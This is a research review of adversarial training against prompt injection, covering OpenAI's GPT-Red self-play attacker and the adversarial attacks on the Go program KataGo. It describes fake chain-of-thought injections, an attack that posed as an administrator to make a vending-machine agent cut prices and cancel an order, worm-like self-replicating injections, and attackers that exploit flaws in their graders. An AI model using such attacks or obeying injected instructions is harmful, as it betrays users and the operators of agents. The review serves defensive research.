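GPT-Red writes a draft attack to a file and passes the file to a tool. The tool inserts the draft in the assigned place, runs the target and returns the result with feedback from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write a program that tests many variants at once. In one case, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

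OpenAI compared this kind of adaptation with repeated independent attempts, using an attacker that had not trained for the task. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded in more cases when it could build on earlier results, and the gap grew as the number of queries increased. Because both versions had the same number of queries, this is stronger evidence that feedback helps than most of the multi-turn comparisons.

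### One round of self-play

Training repeats seven steps:

1. The training system picks a task, with a conversation and a set of files, and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attacker should achieve, for example making the defender delete a directory.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The system discards the test runs.
4. The system checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
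5. It inserts a valid attack and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. It calculates a reward for each side.
7. RL updates both the attacker and the defender.

The final attack faces a new run of the defender, so a draft that worked once by luck will often fail. This favours attacks that work reliably.

The validity check uses both fixed rules and language models. It may require an attack to match the normal format of a tool response or stay within a certain length. Without the check, the attacker could win by changing things a real adversary does not control. For jailbreaks, the check also rejects requests that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation or similar change.

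For indirect injections, the two rewards are not exact opposites. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize some emails, one of which contains an instruction to delete a folder.

| What the agent does | Attacker earns a reward | Defender earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the folder | Yes | No |
| Ignores the instruction and writes the summary | No | Yes |
| Ignores the instruction but writes no summary | No | No |

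The defender gets no reward for refusing to work, and the attacker gets none for merely confusing the defender. For direct injections, which arrive in a chat message, the rewards are often symmetric, and a program checks whether the defender has broken a rule such as never revealing a PIN.

Attackers learned to exploit the grading programs. In one task, the defender had to avoid certain symbols. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the program counted the reply as a violation. OpenAI describes exploiting such ambiguous cases as a common trick, so some of the attackers' measured successes reflect flaws in the grading.

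Most of the tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training. They include web browsing, email and calendar services, coding and using a computer screen. Some require the attacker to hide its instruction in an image. As OpenAI adds new tasks for its models, it can turn them into tests for the attacker.

### What changed during training

OpenAI studied the training process in smaller experiments with direct injections. The attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker began with simple attempts to override the rules and later developed more elaborate attacks. In one of these, the "fake chain of thought", the planted text imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's instruction as its own conclusion.

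When OpenAI tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender, later attackers did better against almost every defender, including the early ones. This suggests that the dips and recoveries didn't come from an endless cycle like the one in the guard example. An attacker that forgot old methods as it learned new ones would have done worse against some early defenders.

Self-play also produced more robust defenders than training against a fixed attacker, even one that could query the defender and refine its attacks. When only the attacker was trained, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained against and was more prone to mode collapse, although OpenAI does not show the data for this comparison.

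Training both sides was not enough to keep attacks varied. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed to a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other defenders. Many attacks did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses. Because the defenders were frozen, the variety came from the differences between them. AdvGRPO's attacker collapsed even though its target was changing, but it faced only one opponent at a time.

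### GPT-Red against people, coding agents and a vending machine

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in a replica of the competition that Dziemian describes. It reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red could test drafts on GPT-5.1 repeatedly, which accounts for part of the difference. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing, and much better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red did better still, so its training also helped.

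OpenAI cautions that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. The result also depends on how human success is measured, since people did much better in Nasr and colleagues' competition when their successes were pooled.

In another test, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. Both could choose which scenario to attack next and apply what they learned in one to the others. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red continued to find attacks. Each attacker had three runs.

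GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a close simulation. It then made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red used invented metadata to pose as a trusted administrator. This shows that an attack can transfer from a simulation to a live agent, but an outsider would rarely have such an accurate simulation.

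### Why the figures for GPT-5.6 differ so much

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, and then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 were therefore not trained together. In tests, GPT-Red can still adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6's replies, but its weights reflect the weaknesses of the older models.

The table gives attack success rates against GPT-5.6. The indirect figure comes from TechRepublic, and the last row is from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions released in August.

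| Test | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red, against Sol | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red, against Sol | 3.77% |
| Direct attacks with a fake chain of thought | 4.1% |
| Hardest held-out attacks, datasets and domains | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0%, after correction of one grading error |
| Older fixed test of attacks through connected services | 0% |

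OpenAI reports the held-out results as robustness of just over 50% to 89%. They look much worse than the 0.05% partly because OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. If 10 of 10,000 attacks against a model worked half the time and the rest never did, the average success rate would be 0.05%, but testing the same model with only those ten attacks would give 50%.

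Some of these tests cover tasks that were not in GPT-5.6's training against attacks. OpenAI held out one dataset from each domain and the whole domain of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 still became more robust on these tasks during training, so it learned more than a list of known attacks. Grading errors and ambiguous cases prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

The difference between direct and indirect injections doesn't fully explain the success rates. Attacks with a fake chain of thought are also direct in this test, but they succeeded about 80 times as often as GPT-Red's direct injections overall. They came from an attacker that specialized in this method. They had succeeded 94.8% of the time against GPT-5.1, so the improvement was still large.

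OpenAI also reports no figure for GPT-5.6 that is directly comparable to the 84% against GPT-5.1. It reports a success rate below 4% against GPT-5.6 in the same competition scenarios, but that rate is averaged over attempts, while the 84% is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded. An attacker with many attempts could succeed in far more than 4% of scenarios.

### Evidence from outside the training loop

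Because GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and much of the evaluation, GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack more than prompt injection in general. The comparison with earlier models doesn't settle this, because GPT-5.6 differs from them in many ways and the earlier models had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the company's announcement. The smaller experiments provide the clearest evidence that self-play itself helps.

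The human attacks are a more independent test, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. But this set was not very hard, since human red-teamers had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios even against GPT-5.1. The older test of connected services is even less informative, because GPT-5.5 Instant had already scored 100% on it, although GPT-Red could reliably break models of that generation.

The training with GPT-Red brought almost no visible gain on a newer set of outside attacks, the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The attack success rate was 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. Luna did slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's indirect tests, where 2.94% of attacks succeeded, but on the Gray Swan attacks the success rate against Luna was more than twice that against Sol.

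A competitor published these figures, and with only 28 scenarios, the small difference between GPT-5.5 and Sol means little. But an improvement as large as the one in OpenAI's tests should have been visible. Most likely, GPT-5.6 became much more robust to attacks that resemble GPT-Red's and improved less against other attacks.

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red's training included fewer jailbreaks, image attacks and multi-turn attacks. In the company's multi-turn jailbreak test, the August versions of GPT-5.6 performed about as well as their recent predecessors. OpenAI considers this test provisional, but the result fits the idea that training against one kind of attack did little to protect against another.

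OpenAI also used tasks it designed to test for excessive refusals. It reports that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and did not refuse legitimate requests by default.

### GPT-6 Astra and other developers

OpenAI continued the approach with its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect injections fell from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% against Astra, and that the success rate of its direct injections fell to 0.01%. Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra.

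The outside test confirms that Astra is more robust, but by about threefold rather than the eighteenfold in OpenAI's test. The number of attempts explains only a little of the difference. If attempts were independent, counting 15 attempts instead of one would reduce the eighteenfold gain to about fourteenfold. Even the outside figure may overstate Astra's robustness, because Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards enabled and used attacks from April 2026 or earlier, months before Astra's release.

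For jailbreaks, the card includes tests with attackers that had supplied no training data. Some of these attackers generated half of the prompts in the fixed tests. Others adapt over several turns, and they also had less success against Astra than against earlier models. OpenAI considers this promising evidence that the robustness generalizes. It is better evidence than a test with GPT-Red alone, but OpenAI built these attackers too.

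GPT-Red has continued to find new kinds of attack. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that in simulations GPT-Red found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, spreading them like a computer worm. OpenAI disclosed this in September 2026, said it had seen no effects outside the simulations, and plans to train future models against such attacks. An attack of this kind could continue after the session in which it began, without further action by the attacker.

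OpenAI expects stronger models and stronger attackers to keep improving each other. But a robust target gives an attacker less to learn from. If 0.21% of attempts succeed, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success only about 1.7% of the time. Feedback on near misses and a mix of weaker defenders can reduce this problem, and GPT-Red's training used both.

Other developers also train against attacks. The GPT-Red paper cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of using RL to train models to resist malicious inputs. It groups Google's 2025 work on defending Gemini with earlier methods that only prompted their attackers or trained them on narrow goals in few environments. This is a competitor's description, and differences in scale do not necessarily lead to differences in results. In Gray Swan benchmark results reported by Anthropic, for example, attacks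 succeeded a tenth as often against Claude Opus 5 as against GPT-5.6 Sol.

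## Does a system hardened against past attackers withstand new ones?

The tests of GPT-6 Astra do not show how well the finished model would withstand a new attacker trained to beat it. The most direct evidence on this question comes from the board game Go, where researchers have repeatedly attacked a superhuman program, including after its developers patched it.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

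KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. It learned by playing against itself and uses tree search to choose each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers had no access to KataGo's weights, but they could run its network on any position and used it to predict KataGo's replies during tree search. Each attacker started with random weights, so it trained against early versions of KataGo before it faced stronger ones.

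The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

A second attacker, trained against the patched KataGo, found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically predicts with over 99% confidence that it will win for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

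This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, because it learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes rather than to play Go well.

### Three defences and their new attackers

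In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using cyclic positions as the starting point for a small share of its training games. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training against the hardened versions, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions that had trained on such positions for longer. They found another cyclic attack and a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. KataGo's developers added examples of both to its training. The cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

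Their second defence alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker for nine rounds:

1. KataGo trained from its previous version, playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill.
2. The attacker trained from its previous version against the new, frozen KataGo.

Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the previous attacker at 256 visits. To test the final version, Tseng and colleagues used the ninth attacker and two others that had never faced the versions in between.

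The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The new program was trained from scratch through self-play.

| Target | Attacker | Target's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
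| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Further-trained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Further-trained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New attacker from an early checkpoint | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New attacker from the original cyclic one | 512 | 91% | 9% |
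| Transformer program | Further-trained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 81% result is the closest to a test with an entirely new attacker. This attacker started from an early checkpoint of the original one, saved before the original had learned the cyclic attack, and then trained directly against the final target. It still found a cyclic attack. Its training took 1,401 GPU-days (days on one Nvidia V100 chip), including those spent on the checkpoint. That is 5% of the target's 28,296 GPU-days, but most of those went into the original KataGo. It is about a fifth of the roughly 6,600 GPU-days that the hardening added.

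Hardening helped when KataGo searched more. At 4,096 visits, the two new attackers won only 4% and 5% of games. But the ninth attacker won 59% at the same setting, so the weakness remained.

In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, KataGo's developer says patches fix so little because cyclic positions vary so much. The size of the ring, the state of the group inside it and many other features can combine in an enormous number of ways. Cyclic positions are rare in self-play, and each attacker settles on one or two variants that work. The variants look like the same attack to a human and have the same answer, which is to capture the inner group first, but KataGo learned that answer mainly for the variants it had seen.

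A later architecture seems to do better, but the evidence for this comes from old attacks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original cyclic attacker, this design reduced the attack's measured probability of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against Tseng and colleagues' transformer program at 512 visits, but won 78% after further training, even though the program was then using far more search. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo's developers have released since May 2024, and no later study appears to have done so.

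### Two tables with the same diagonal

When both sides change, a developer can test every attacker against every version of the target. Suppose that three attackers each trained against one version, and that each cell gives the attack success rate. In the first invented example, old attacks stay blocked:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | **60%** | 10% | 5% |
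| Attacker 2 | 70% | **60%** | 10% |
| Attacker 3 | 80% | 70% | **60%** |

In the second, the first attack works again on the third version:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | **60%** | 10% | 60% |
| Attacker 2 | 10% | **60%** | 10% |
| Attacker 3 | 60% | 10% | **60%** |

The diagonals are identical in both cases. Each step along the diagonal changes both the target and the attacker. The patch lowers attack success by 50 points, and the new attacker raises it by 50 points. Even a developer who replays the latest attack after each patch would see the same sequence in either case: 60%, 10%, 60%, 10%, 60%.

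The tables differ in their other cells. In the first, version 3 resists both old attackers, and attacker 3 beats every earlier version, most easily the oldest, so both sides have improved. In the second, version 3 has the same weakness as version 1, and attacker 3 has rediscovered the first attack, as in the guard example.

Tseng and colleagues built such a table for their nine rounds, and it resembled the first example. With at least 16 visits, KataGo usually beat all earlier attackers, and attackers generally did well against earlier versions of KataGo. OpenAI's results for GPT-Red followed a similar pattern. *RvB* (2026) reports half of such a table for guardrails on a language model. Over four rounds, the guardrails got better at blocking earlier attacks, which is evidence against a cycle, but they still blocked only 45% of attacks in the final round.

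A low number on the diagonal can also come from a poorly trained attacker. In the Go experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against their own targets, so those versions of KataGo looked unusually secure. But the ninth attacker beat all three versions, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck on strategies they could not improve.

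The choice of score also affects the result. *CHASE* (2026) trained a language model and an attacker against each other for three rounds. The attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 76%, but its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how harmful and useful the replies are, fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The defender's score on five held-out attacks improved after every round, but by less each time. *CHASE* interprets the shrinking gains as convergence, though the same pattern would appear if the remaining weaknesses lay outside those five attacks.

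### Testing with a newly trained attacker

Even the first table doesn't show how secure version 3 is. The attackers in the table may all derive from one original and attack in similar ways, and the target has trained against most of them. The table needs another row for an attacker trained from scratch against the final version, with a stated amount of computation.

The first table doesn't show whether the patches made new attacks harder to find or only blocked the old ones. Suppose a new attacker needs 100 GPU-days to reach 60% success against version 1. If another needs 1,000 GPU-days to reach 60% against version 3, this kind of attack now takes ten times as much compute. If it needs only 100, the patches have blocked the old attacks without making new ones any harder to find.

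Training new attackers against a frozen system can reveal real progress. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play. The researchers trained new attackers against frozen checkpoints of Solly. In a small three-player version of the game, the attackers' average reward fell to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced checkpoints. In some games, a computer can calculate the best possible attacker, but Go and language are far too large for this. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does the calculation with linear programming, and warns that tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle players.

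A new attacker can miss weaknesses that an older line of attackers would find. Against the hardened KataGo at 4,096 visits, the attacker from the early checkpoint won 4% of games, while the ninth attacker won 59%. It therefore makes sense to train several new attackers, continue training the old ones and report the best result.

The test also needs to give the attacker a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues' original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked at high search levels. A test that stopped before then would have made KataGo look secure. Plotting attack success against compute is more informative than reporting a single point, although Tseng and colleagues caution that the curve is hard to extrapolate.

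### Cost as a measure of security

Tseng and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. For a given success rate q, the target's robustness is

C(q) = the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins at least a share q of games

The attacker is not allowed to use more computation per move than the target. An experiment can only show that C(q) is no higher than the compute used to train the attacker it found, because a better training method might need less. In Go, C(50%) also cannot exceed the compute used to train the target, since a copy of the target wins half its games against the original. An attacker who can see the weights could make that copy without any training.

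The original cyclic attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train, and the one that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo took 3,671, which is 65% more, for a lower win rate. As a share of the target's own training, the computation fell from 10% to 9% because KataGo had also trained for longer, but an outsider still has to supply the full amount. However, most of the 3,671 GPU-days went into an attacker that Wang and colleagues had already trained further against a hardened KataGo. Someone who had that attacker needed only 293 more GPU-days, or 0.7% of the target's training. The relative figure is even less useful for the transformer program, whose attacker took 467% of the target's computation mainly because the target had trained so briefly.

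The compute needed for an attack also depends on how much the target searches. At 256 visits, the attacker from the early checkpoint won over 60% of games against the hardened KataGo after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original attacker needed to learn to exploit the original KataGo. At 4,096 visits, it never won more than a few percent of games. Hardening therefore increased the compute needed for this attack only when KataGo searched more.

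Researchers have also begun to measure how much computation it takes to attack and defend language models. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots the risk of a successful attack against the attacker's computation, and finds that the benefit of a larger model depends on the attack. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computation a defender needs to reduce attack success to 10% without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy. In one case study with small text classifiers, larger models needed less defence computation relative to their original training. But when the classifiers trained against a weak attack that inserts random tokens, none reached the target. Both sides' computation matters because, as *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) points out, an increase on either side could change the success rate drastically.

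### Attackers with less access

One objection is that such tests give attackers more access than they would really have. The Go attackers could play unlimited games against a frozen copy of KataGo and consult its network at every move. Anyone can do this with an open-source program, but a company can limit queries to a commercial chat model, ban accounts and change the model during the attack. Laboratory tests may therefore greatly underestimate the resources needed to attack such a model.

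An attacker may be able to practise on one system and attack another. Without further training, the cyclic attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People have used the same idea much more successfully. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. Other players have used cyclic attacks to beat several other programs. The attack took thousands of GPU-days to find but almost no computation to use afterwards.

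A developer can address the objection by repeating the test with different levels of access. For a chat model, one attacker might see the target's reasoning and make unlimited attempts, while another sees only the replies and has a limited number of queries. A third could practise on an open model and get a single attempt on the real target. If only the first succeeds, restricting access protects the target, but that protection may disappear if the weights leak or someone publishes the attack.

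### From Go to language models

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because robustness should be easier to achieve there. KataGo plays far better than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and a player loses nothing useful by becoming harder to beat. The defenders also knew which kind of attack to expect. A language model faces a much larger range of inputs and has to remain helpful, so it is probably harder to protect.

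Mode collapse can also leave a language model with a narrow range of attacks to train on, much as each of KataGo's attackers settled on one or two variants. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the share of the defender's training attacks that used a hypothetical framing rose from 16% to 56% over six rounds.

Language models may generalize better from the attacks they see, though, because they learn from a huge variety of text, whereas KataGo learned almost entirely from games against itself, in which cyclic positions are rare. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which introduced AdvGame, tested its finished models with attacks that adapt to each target. On a Qwen model, training reduced the success rate of PAIR from 45.0% to 7.2% and of a gradient attack from 61.6% to 25.3%. These attacks search for individual prompts and do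 not train a new attacker, but they are a stronger test than replaying old attacks.

Developers also have defences that KataGo lacks. KataGo must respond to any legal position the attacker creates, while a chat service can refuse a request or suspend an account. An agent system can also be designed to limit what a successful prompt injection achieves. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that optimizes prompt injections against each defence, argues that it is difficult to win by hardening a detector, because the attacker can always rerun the optimization against the new version. The strongest defences it tested, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where each tool's inputs may come from. For example, an agent could be allowed to take a payment's recipient only from the user's request, however persuasive an email is.
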